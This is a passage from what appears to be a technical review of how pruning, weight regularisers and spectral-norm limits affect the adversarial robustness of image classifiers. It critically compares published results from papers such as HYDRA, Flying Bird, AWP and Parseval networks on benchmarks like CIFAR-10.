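| 87.5% | 86.8% | 52.4% | 25.8% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 42.8% | 15.8% |

Clean accuracy was highest at 87.5% sparsity, but accuracy under perturbations of 1/255 had already fallen by nine points there. Anyone selecting on clean accuracy alone would have chosen that network. The three-point gain at 50% sparsity was measured on only 256 test images and could be due to chance. Results were similar under an attack that changed at most 70 pixels, with accuracy of 47.7% without pruning, 48.4% with half the weights kept and 25.1% with a sixteenth kept.

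Against the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, by contrast, Merkle and colleagues found that filter-pruned networks could beat the unpruned one even at high compression, a result they call intriguing. Removing filters at random did best. But the attack was probably failing. It left the unpruned network with 61.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 10, whereas PGD had cut accuracy to 34.8% while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale that their definitions imply, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.5, so the ℓ2 budget includes every perturbation that PGD could use. The ℓ2 attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, and filter pruning may only appear better because the attack missed more of them on those networks.

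The PGD test is sounder, though its largest budget is an eighth of the usual one. Merkle and colleagues assumed that pruning does not mask gradients but did not check this, since they ran only gradient-based attacks. Filter pruning may also have its own effects, since Barsbey and colleagues relate filter-level sparsity to a layer's operator norms, which measure how much the layer can stretch an input.

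### Ill-conditioned weights

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, offer an explanation for the threshold. Moderate pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, they argue, but heavy pruning makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned, which means that their condition number κ is large. For a full-rank square matrix W and an input x with a perturbation δ,

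‖Wδ‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

This holds because W stretches δ by at most its largest singular value and x by at least its smallest. A layer with a large κ can therefore shrink the image's signal while stretching the perturbation. In the two-by-two example above, zeroing the −1 raised the condition number from 1 to 2.6. Very heavy pruning can zero out an entire row or column, which may leave a singular value of zero. Feng and colleagues treat the condition number as infinite in that case, although the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one stays finite.

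However, the inequality describes the worst possible image. A layer with a zero singular value ignores some input direction, which is harmless if that direction doesn't help to tell the classes apart. Methods that reduce rank set singular values to zero on purpose.

Their main theorem does not show that pruning causes ill-conditioning either. It states that

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits. Feng and colleagues reason that pruning lowers ‖W‖, so κ has to rise. That would follow only if L stayed put. For the linear map in their proof, L is at most 2‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 1. A condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix and cannot push κ up.

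The proposed method has two parts. It removes the weights whose deletion would change the loss on adversarial examples least, and it adds the penalty

Σ log(τ + ‖W‖F²)

summed over the layers, where ‖W‖F is the Frobenius norm and τ is 0.0001. Feng and colleagues call this a condition number constraint, but it limits the overall scale of the weights, which does not affect the condition number. They do report lower condition numbers in the networks trained with it.

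All of their networks went through adversarial training, so the results cannot show what pruning does to an ordinary network. They do use AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights before pruning, robust accuracy was:

| Sparsity | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

The penalty prevented most of the drop in robust accuracy between 90% and 95% pruning. Over the same range, two earlier methods for pruning adversarially trained networks fell from about 49% to 47.5%. The penalty helped less on VGG-16, where the new method fell from 49.5% to 46.4%. In the wide network, clean accuracy declined first, falling from 89.6% to 84.9% even with the penalty.

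This is good evidence that the penalty helps very sparse networks, but conditioning may not be the reason. A penalty on the size of the weights can also change the effective learning rate, as weight decay does, and Feng and colleagues did not test for that. Their claim that moderate sparsity improves robustness has weaker support. They base this claim on a rise in accuracy under PGD from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity, but in their main results the same type of network has 57.6% accuracy under PGD at that sparsity.

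### What pruning achieves on its own

The largest gains for networks without adversarial training come from *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026). The method keeps the weights of a trained 50-layer network fixed and learns which ones to remove. It favours weights whose gradients have the same sign across several styles of image, such as photographs and cartoons. On a seven-class collection of such images, an 80% sparse network did far better than the original under PGD attacks with five or ten steps.

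| Budget | Unpruned | 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% |

On a style of image that the network had not seen in training, pruning raised accuracy at 2/255 by 22 points, but at 8/255 accuracy was 4.4% before pruning and 4.1% after. On a second collection, with 65 classes, pruning raised accuracy at 2/255 from 19.1% to 34.5%.

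These gains are too large to be chance, but they need a stronger test. Learning the mask took up to 100,000 further training steps, and the unpruned network had no comparable extra training. If those steps enlarged the logits, PGD could have overestimated the pruned network's robustness, which AutoAttack would probably reveal. The experiment also has no robustness figures for magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, so it cannot separate the effect of sparsity from that of choosing these particular weights. At 8/255, the unpruned network had 65.1% accuracy under the one-step attack and 5.7% under PGD, which shows how weak one-step attacks are.

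Moderate pruning alone can therefore shrink an ordinary network without making it easier to fool. It may also add some resistance to perturbations well below the standard budget of 8/255, but it does not provide a usable defence at that budget. Robustness can collapse while clean accuracy is still rising, so anyone who prunes a network for other reasons needs to attack the pruned version to find out whether they have pruned too much.

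## Pruning and other weight regularisers during adversarial training

An ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy to lose to pruning at a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network of modest size classifies about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and pruning can destroy much of that accuracy. Anyone who wants a small robust network therefore needs to know how much robustness remains after pruning. Other researchers remove weights during adversarial training to stop the network overfitting to the attacked training images.

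Papers on both subjects report "improved robustness", which can mean two things. Sometimes the sparse network is more robust than the dense, unpruned network. More often it is less robust than the dense network but more robust than a network pruned by another method.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. In an example from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The network's robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 56.8% shortly after the first drop and 48.6% at the end of training.

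Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs and found that robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 43% on test images and 84% on training images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalisation gap. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test clean accuracy is always below ten points.

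Monitoring clean accuracy does not reveal the decline. In a similar experiment in *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), robust accuracy fell from a peak of 51.1% to 43.6% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.4%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the saved copy of the weights, or checkpoint, that does best on held-out attacked images. This takes almost no extra computation, so a regulariser that only prevents the late decline should be compared with the dense network's best checkpoint, not its last.

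### Learning which weights to remove

Sparsity reduces robustness more than it reduces clean accuracy. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed 75% of the weights from a small convolutional network before training it. The sparse network reached 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy with ordinary training, but only 74% of its robust accuracy with adversarial training at 8/255.

HYDRA, the pruning method that gives the paper its name, chooses weights by the adversarial loss instead of by their size:

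1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one an importance score. Each layer then uses only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower the loss on attacked images.
3. Delete the weights outside the final selection and train the rest adversarially.

The second step approximately solves

min over s of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ ⊙ m(s), x + δ, y) ]

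where θ holds the frozen weights, s the scores, and m(s) the mask, which has a 1 for each weight in use and a 0 for each of the others. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask of ones and zeros has no useful gradient, so the method ignores the cut-off when it computes gradients and updates every score. A weight that is out of use can therefore come back if its score grows.

The starting scores matter a great deal. Sehwag and colleagues make them proportional to the trained weights, so the search begins with the weights that magnitude pruning would keep. With random starting scores, networks pruned to 90% sparsity had about 45% robust accuracy, slightly less than a sparse network trained from scratch.

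The full method was tested on VGG-16, which has 15 million weights, using 50-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The dense network had 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | Trained from scratch | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

HYDRA's advantage grew with sparsity, but all the pruned networks were less robust than the dense one. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 48.3% for the dense network to 44.8% at 95% sparsity. Removing whole filters reduced robustness far more. With half the filters gone, robust accuracy under PGD fell from about 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and 38.0% with HYDRA.

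In a few cases the pruned network was more robust than the dense one. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, pruning 90% of a wide residual network raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%. The pruned network had also had an extra round of training, which may account for some of the gain.

In another experiment from the paper, Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on clean images, which had 0% robust accuracy, and used the adversarial loss to choose half of its weights to delete, without retraining the rest. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. In the experiments by Merkle and colleagues, magnitude pruning at the same sparsity had added only about three points at 1/255, although on a different network. Sparsity itself can hardly explain such a difference. Using the adversarial loss to choose which of 15 million weights to keep is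 a form of adversarial training.

HYDRA remains in use. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* applies HYDRA and a successor called HARP to conventional networks before converting them into spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses to save energy. HYDRA prunes every layer by the same proportion, while HARP learns both how many weights to keep in each layer and which ones.

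### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Adversarial training can fail on a small network trained from the start, which would otherwise be a simpler way to get one than pruning. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with different numbers of filters in each layer. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the narrowest adversarially trained network reached only 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked digits, the same score as labelling every image a 1. Mądry and colleagues had already seen the same kind of collapse.

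Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations worked, each with just one of the ten seeds. Copying the initial weights of a wider network did not help either.

A network four times as wide trained without trouble, and pruning it to the narrowest size kept 96.2% clean and 89.4% robust accuracy. So the narrowest network has enough capacity to classify digits robustly, but adversarial training from scratch rarely finds suitable weights. Some of the extra weights thought necessary for robustness may therefore be needed only during training.

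Their ADMM-based pruning method is itself a regulariser. It keeps a second, sparse copy of the weights and adds a penalty to the adversarial loss that pulls the real weights towards the copy. After each stretch of training, it rebuilds the copy from the largest current weights or filters. The weights it eventually deletes are already close to zero.

On CIFAR-10 the result depended on the architecture. The narrowest version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, again failed to learn from scratch, with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Pruning a wider LeNet to the same size left 31 to 32% robust accuracy. A residual network with a sixteenth of the usual width did learn from scratch, reaching 57.2% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy, but pruning a wider one to that size gave about 64% and 38%. At twice that width, the difference in robust accuracy was less than a percentage point. Ye and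 colleagues conclude that training a small network from scratch cannot give both robustness and high clean accuracy. That fits the networks that failed to learn, but it is too strong for the residual networks, where the disadvantage of training from scratch shrank quickly as width increased. None of the pruned residual networks matched the full-width network's 49.3% robust accuracy.

### Sparsity as a cure for overfitting

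Chen and colleagues tried two ways of using sparsity to reduce robust overfitting. Static sparsity fixes the set of surviving weights before adversarial training begins. Their version, Robust Bird, trains a dense network on clean images for a few epochs and records after each one which weights magnitude pruning would remove. Once that set stops changing much, the method deletes those weights, returns the others to their initial values and starts adversarial training. Using clean images for this search took less computation than using attacked images and, on CIFAR-100, led to slightly more robust networks.

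Dynamic sparsity lets the set of retained weights change during adversarial training. Flying Bird starts from a random sparse network. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest weights and restores the same number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients and starting them at zero. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity, pruning more when the robust generalisation gap has been growing and restoring more when the loss on held-out images has stopped changing.

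The results below are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The small dense network has about as many weights as the networks with 80% sparsity.

| Network | Best checkpoint | End of training | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1% | 43.6% | 38.8 points |
| Small dense | 49.0% | 44.2% | 21.7 points |
| Random pruning, 80% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 25.7 points |
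| Robust Bird, 80% | 50.2% | 46.1% | 23.4 points |
| Flying Bird+, 80% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 23.9 points |
| Flying Bird+, 90% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 15.2 points |

Sparsity clearly reduces robust overfitting. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ lost 1.6 points after its peak, compared with 7.5 for the dense network. But its final accuracy was still below that of the dense network with early stopping. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 47.4% for the dense network and 47.1% for Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity. At the end of training, Flying Bird+ scored 44.1% and the dense network 41.6%.

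The gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images is a poor measure of success, because it also shrinks when a network does worse on its training images. For Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity, the gap shrank by 14.9 points, but only 3.9 of those came from higher accuracy on attacked test images. The other 11 came from lower accuracy on attacked training images. The largest reduction that Chen and colleagues highlight is 34.4 points on CIFAR-100, where the best robust accuracy was 26.7%, slightly below the dense network's 26.9%. At 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the small dense network had the smallest gap, but its best robust accuracy was only 46.0%.

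The method's practical advantage is that it reduces training computation. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ matched the dense network's peak robustness with about 16% of the arithmetic operations in training. The savings are much smaller on ordinary hardware because the zeroed weights are scattered.

### Testing the pruning methods under one attack

Pruning papers cannot be compared reliably because they use different networks, training methods and attacks. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for producing networks that are both sparse and robust, and found that only nine of the original papers had used AutoAttack. They obtained usable code for 11 methods and tested them on two architectures and two datasets at three levels of sparsity. Their benchmark applies AutoAttack at 8/255 to the whole test set. Where they could compare their results with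 published PGD figures at similar sparsity, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher.

They also tested magnitude pruning, which most papers on more complex methods had left out, both in its plain form and with LAMP, a rule that takes little compute and sets a different sparsity for each layer. These are the AutoAttack results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
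|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| ADMM pruning | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Flying Bird | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |

Much of the apparent benefit of specialised methods disappears once magnitude pruning can vary the sparsity between layers, as it does with LAMP. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning drops from 8.8 points to 1.8, and ADMM pruning is almost level with magnitude pruning. Some other methods do worse than magnitude pruning with LAMP, but the best still beat it by about four points at 90% sparsity and 8.5 at 99%. HARP and Flying Bird also let sparsity vary between layers, and Piras and colleagues think this explains their success.

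The quality of the dense network also affects the ranking. At 90% sparsity, HARP lost 4.1 points of robust accuracy from a dense network that had 49.5%, while ADMM pruning lost only 0.7 points from one that had 44.4%. HARP still produced the more robust pruned network, so part of its lead may come from better adversarial training before pruning.

In this setting, none of the methods that prune an already trained network made it more robust. Elsewhere in the benchmark, however, HYDRA gained one point on VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, and HARP raised a residual network on SVHN from 42.1% to almost 46% at 95% sparsity. HARP's dense network was unusually weak in that case, as HYDRA's had 44.7% on the same data.

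The ranking also changes with the perturbation budget. When Piras and colleagues varied the budget on CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust of the three leading methods against small perturbations, Flying Bird led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA did best against larger perturbations.

Among methods that remove whole filters, TwinRep performed best. It replaces each weight with the product of two trainable numbers. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, it kept 44.3% robust accuracy, while the other methods had between 28.6% and 41.6%. According to Piras and colleagues, training the two factors works much like weight decay, because it shrinks the weights so that removing them does less harm.

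### Weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation

Most adversarial training uses weight decay, but it does not prevent robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues used a standard setting of 0.0005, and their dense network still lost 7.5 points after its peak. They also cite earlier experiments in which weight decay failed to solve the problem.

The strength of weight decay can change robust accuracy. In networks with batch normalisation, stronger weight decay acts partly like a higher learning rate, and Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting is closely tied to the learning rate schedule. Two regularisers tested with different weight decay are therefore hard to compare, and an untuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

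Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does much more to counter robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang noticed that as overfitting sets in, small random changes to the weights begin to raise the loss on attacked images more steeply. Their method trains the network to keep this loss low even after the worst small change to its weights:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ in each layer l

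Here w is the set of weights, v is the change to them, and ρ is the average loss on attacked images. The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size has little meaning. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes no output.

For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs PGD to find an adversarial perturbation of each image.
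2. It shifts the weights within the limit, in the direction that most increases the average loss on those attacked images. A single gradient step is enough.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. It undoes the shift and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Each image has its own perturbation, but the whole batch shares the same shift in the weights. The method penalises weights whose good performance depends on their exact values, without removing any weights or limiting their size.

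Wu, Xia and Wang found that networks whose loss changes little when their weights change tend to have a small robust generalisation gap, but such networks are not necessarily the most robust. Early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap of the methods they compared, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it halted training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is meant to let training continue without the gap widening.

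*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) supports this account. It attributes most of AWP's gain to a reduction in robust overfitting, and finds that small weight perturbations improve the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones make it worse. The paper's explanation is that the network must use capacity to resist changes to its weights, which leaves less for resisting changes to its input.

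### Growing a network instead of pruning it

AWP also supplies most of the gain in *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which does the opposite of pruning by starting with a narrow network and widening it during adversarial training. Its 18-layer residual network has eight blocks, each of which starts at a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals, the method widens one block by about 15%. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so adding them does not immediately change the network's predictions.

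To choose which block to widen, GRAPE collects each block's representations of a batch of attacked images and computes their entropy-based effective rank from the singular values. It divides this rank by the block's current internal width and widens the block with the highest ratio, on the reasoning that this block has too few units for the number of dimensions its representations occupy. GRAPE does not try to reduce the rank itself.

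GRAPE combines this growth with a smoothing penalty that builds on AWP and adapts to how vulnerable each image is. Ye, Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Weights, relative to the full network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network from the start | 100% | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 75% | 82.82% | 53.28% |
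| Smoothing only | 100% | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Smoothing, growth in a fixed order | 100% | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Smoothing, guided growth (GRAPE) | 79% | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Smoothing alone provides 4.35 of the 5.24 points that GRAPE gains over ordinary adversarial training. The comparison uses the full network's best result, so the gain goes beyond what early stopping would achieve, though clean accuracy falls by about one point. Growth without smoothing adds 1.58 points with a quarter fewer weights. It is unusual for a smaller network to outperform the standard one in this way.

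Guiding the growth by effective rank matters much less. It adds 0.42 points over widening the blocks in a fixed order, a difference that could disappear with another random seed, but it uses about a fifth fewer weights. Ye, Zhou and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and a smoothing penalty could plausibly make PGD less effective, so the size of all these gains is uncertain.

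## Limiting the spectral norm of each layer

Limiting the spectral norm of each layer guarantees a bound on how far a perturbation can move the network's output. The methods so far, which remove weights or make the loss depend less on their exact values, don't guarantee one. If the margin is large enough, we can use this bound to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

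### From layer norms to a safe radius

Suppose a network with K layers processes an image x and a perturbed copy x + δ. The first layer multiplies both by W₁ and adds the same constants to both, so its outputs differ by W₁δ. The length of this difference is at most σ₁‖δ‖₂, where σ₁ is the spectral norm of W₁. ReLU cannot increase the difference, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The second layer stretches the difference by at most σ₂, and so on up to the logits:

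‖change in the logits‖₂ ≤ σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_K · ‖δ‖₂

The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm.

An attacker who can move the vector of logits by a distance r does the most damage by lowering the top logit by r/√2 and raising the runner-up by the same amount, which reduces the margin m by √2·r. Since r is at most L‖δ‖₂, the prediction cannot change as long as

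‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L)

If three layers each have a spectral norm of 2, L is at most 8. With a margin of 4, the safe radius is 4 / (1.41 × 8), or about 0.35. If each norm is 1 and the margin is 1, the radius is about 0.71. The radius depends only on the ratio of margin to L, so it doubles when the margin falls to a quarter of its previous value and L falls to an eighth.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away in ℓ2 distance. A network built to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

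Once L is known, computing the radius takes one run of the network. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the relation to certify images and to train networks with larger certified radii. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

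### Penalties, rescaling and orthogonal weights

The simplest way to keep L small is to add the squared spectral norms to the loss:

loss + (λ/2) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²)

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed penalising the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix to raise accuracy on clean test images. Weight decay shrinks all the singular values of a matrix, including those for directions that carry useful information, whereas the gradient of the spectral penalty acts only on the largest one. With large training batches on CIFAR-100, one network reached 69.7% clean accuracy with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With small batches, weight decay did slightly better.

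Computing every singular value after each training step would take too long, so Yoshida and Miyato use power iteration. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W. Each round enlarges the part of v that lies in the direction W stretches most, and the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ approaches the spectral norm. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Because the weights change little between training steps, one round per step is enough when it starts from the previous step's v.

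The estimates approach the true value from below. This hardly matters for a penalty, but in a guarantee an underestimate of L makes the safe radius look larger than it is. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

Spectral normalisation rescales the weights instead of adding a penalty. In the version that Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, use, the layer replaces W by

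W / max(1, σ/β)

so a matrix with a norm below the limit β stays as it is, and a larger one shrinks until its norm equals β.

For a convolutional layer, Yoshida and Miyato arrange the filter weights in a matrix and take the norm of that matrix. The layer can stretch a perturbation much more than the matrix does, because the filter slides over the image and a change to one pixel affects many outputs. When Farnia and colleagues limited the matrix norm to 1.60 in a network with two convolutional layers, the layers' true norms were 7.72 and 7.45, so the bound on L was about 22 times as large as intended. Their method runs the convolution itself inside the power iteration, and it kept both layers' true norms at 1.60.

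Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, go further and push all the singular values towards 1, which makes the rows of each matrix perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Such a matrix has a condition number of 1. Their penalty is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and β now sets the strength of the penalty. After each ordinary training step, they take one step to reduce it:

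W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), so values below 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. The CIFAR networks use β = 0.0003, so each correction is tiny and the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal.

Residual networks need another change because each block adds its input to its output. Even if the block itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 20 such blocks give a bound of 2²⁰, about a million. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the input and output instead, which keeps the bound at 1.

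Cisse and colleagues tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the perturbation was a hundredth as long as the image, the Parseval version had 81.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it had 55.4%, compared with 44.6%. At the largest perturbation, about a forty-fifth of the image's length, the Parseval version's lead on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.9 points. A version with orthogonal weights but no averaging had 61.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that perturbation, lower than the ordinary network's 67.2%.

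All of these figures come from attacks using the fast gradient sign method, at perturbations well below the usual 8/255, so they cannot establish whether a Parseval network would withstand PGD.

Cisse and colleagues also measured the dimension of representations in these experiments. In fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer, they counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the third hidden layer. An ordinary network with weight decay needed about 10, and a network trained on one-step adversarial examples needed about 8. The Parseval network needed nearly 1,700, although on CIFAR-10 it resisted the one-step attack as well as the adversarially trained network did. Orthogonal weights discourage low-dimensional representations because they preserve every direction. If the gains against weak attacks are real, a network can achieve them without compressing its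 representations.

Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, report much larger gains from a spectral penalty on a network that classifies German traffic signs. Accuracy under DeepFool rose from 40.1% without the penalty to 69.3% with the standard version and 88.9% with their faster approximation. They did not use PGD, and one of their results suggests that the attacks were failing. Under the one-step attack, accuracy with the faster method stayed above 50% until the budget reached 0.64, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn every image the same flat grey.

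### Spectral normalisation during adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues added spectral normalisation to adversarial training to narrow the robust generalisation gap. Leaving out a minor term, their theorem states that, with high probability,

test error under attack ≤ training error at margin γ + O( √( (B + ε)² d² h log(dh) Φ / (γ²n) ) )

Here the training error at margin γ is the share of attacked training images with a margin of γ or less. The network has d layers of h units, B is the greatest length of an input, and n is the number of training images. Φ measures the network's complexity, and for a one-step ℓ2 attack it is

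Φ = { P · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S) }² · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖F²/σᵢ²

P is the product of all the spectral norms, S is σ₁ + σ₁σ₂ + … + σ₁σ₂…σ_d, and κ is the smallest possible length of the loss gradient. The last sum adds up the stable ranks of the layers.

When ε is zero, this reduces to the corresponding bound for clean images. The extra term arises because changing the weights also changes the perturbation that the attack produces. It grows quickly with the norms. For three layers and ε/κ = 1, the expression in braces is 904 when each layer has norm 2 and 4 when each has norm 1. Reducing the norms improves the bound less if the margin γ also shrinks.

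The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it covers only images perturbed by a specified attack, not every perturbation within the budget. It also limits only the gap between training and test error, so it does not guarantee low test error for a network that fits its training data badly.

Farnia and colleagues trained networks against 15-step PGD, with and without spectral normalisation, and chose β on held-out images. The attack's ℓ2 budget was a twentieth of the average ℓ2 norm of an image. They measured accuracy on attacked test images.

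| Data and network | Attack | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 50% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ∞ | 44% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ2 | 53% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ∞ | 48% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | ℓ2 | 49% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | ℓ∞ | 44% | 53% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 78% | 81% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | ℓ2 | 97% | 97% |

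The gains on CIFAR-10 are large and consistent, and normalisation adds little training time, about 5% for AlexNet, an early convolutional design. The method worked as the theory suggests, by reducing overfitting. Normalisation lowered AlexNet's accuracy on training images under the ℓ2 attack from 99% to 92% while raising its test accuracy.

However, the networks without normalisation had no regulariser at all. In a separate comparison using AlexNet and the ℓ2 attack, accuracy on attacked validation images was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout (which switches off random units during training), 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Weight decay alone achieved more than half of spectral normalisation's gain. These accuracies were also measured at the end of training, after robust overfitting had lowered them, and early stopping would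 probably have helped the unregularised network most. Spectral normalisation beat weight decay by five points, but this experiment doesn't show how much of that lead would remain with early stopping and under AutoAttack.

### Why small norms may not help

The product of the layer norms can greatly overestimate L, because consecutive layers often stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together (ignoring ReLU) they leave every vector unchanged, so L is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound grows to about a million while L is still 1.

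In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) prove that a ReLU network with a Lipschitz constant of zero can have arbitrarily large layer norms. For instance, if one layer multiplies a number by 1,000 and applies ReLU, and the next multiplies the result by −1,000 and applies ReLU again, the output is always zero.

They also prove that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, provided that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. L measures the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, but an attacker has to stay near a real image, so a network is robust if it is flat around every image, even if it is very steep in between. A penalty on the whole network's Jacobian directly targets steepness near the images.

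Neither proof contradicts the safe radius. A small L with a large margin is enough for robustness, and the proofs show only that a network can be robust without it. The experiments are more damaging to the case for spectral penalties. Liang and Huang trained four kinds of network on clean CIFAR-10 images with weight decay, with a cap on the singular values of each layer, or with penalties on two other matrix norms. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 8/255, all of them had essentially zero accuracy. At 1/255, the cap on singular values gave these results:

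| Network | No cap | Cap of 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 27.7% |

A moderate cap raised ResNet-18's accuracy by up to six points, but VGG-11 and RegNetX lost accuracy at every setting, and the tightest cap harmed all four networks. Strong weight decay had a similar effect. It raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.3% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 28.2%.

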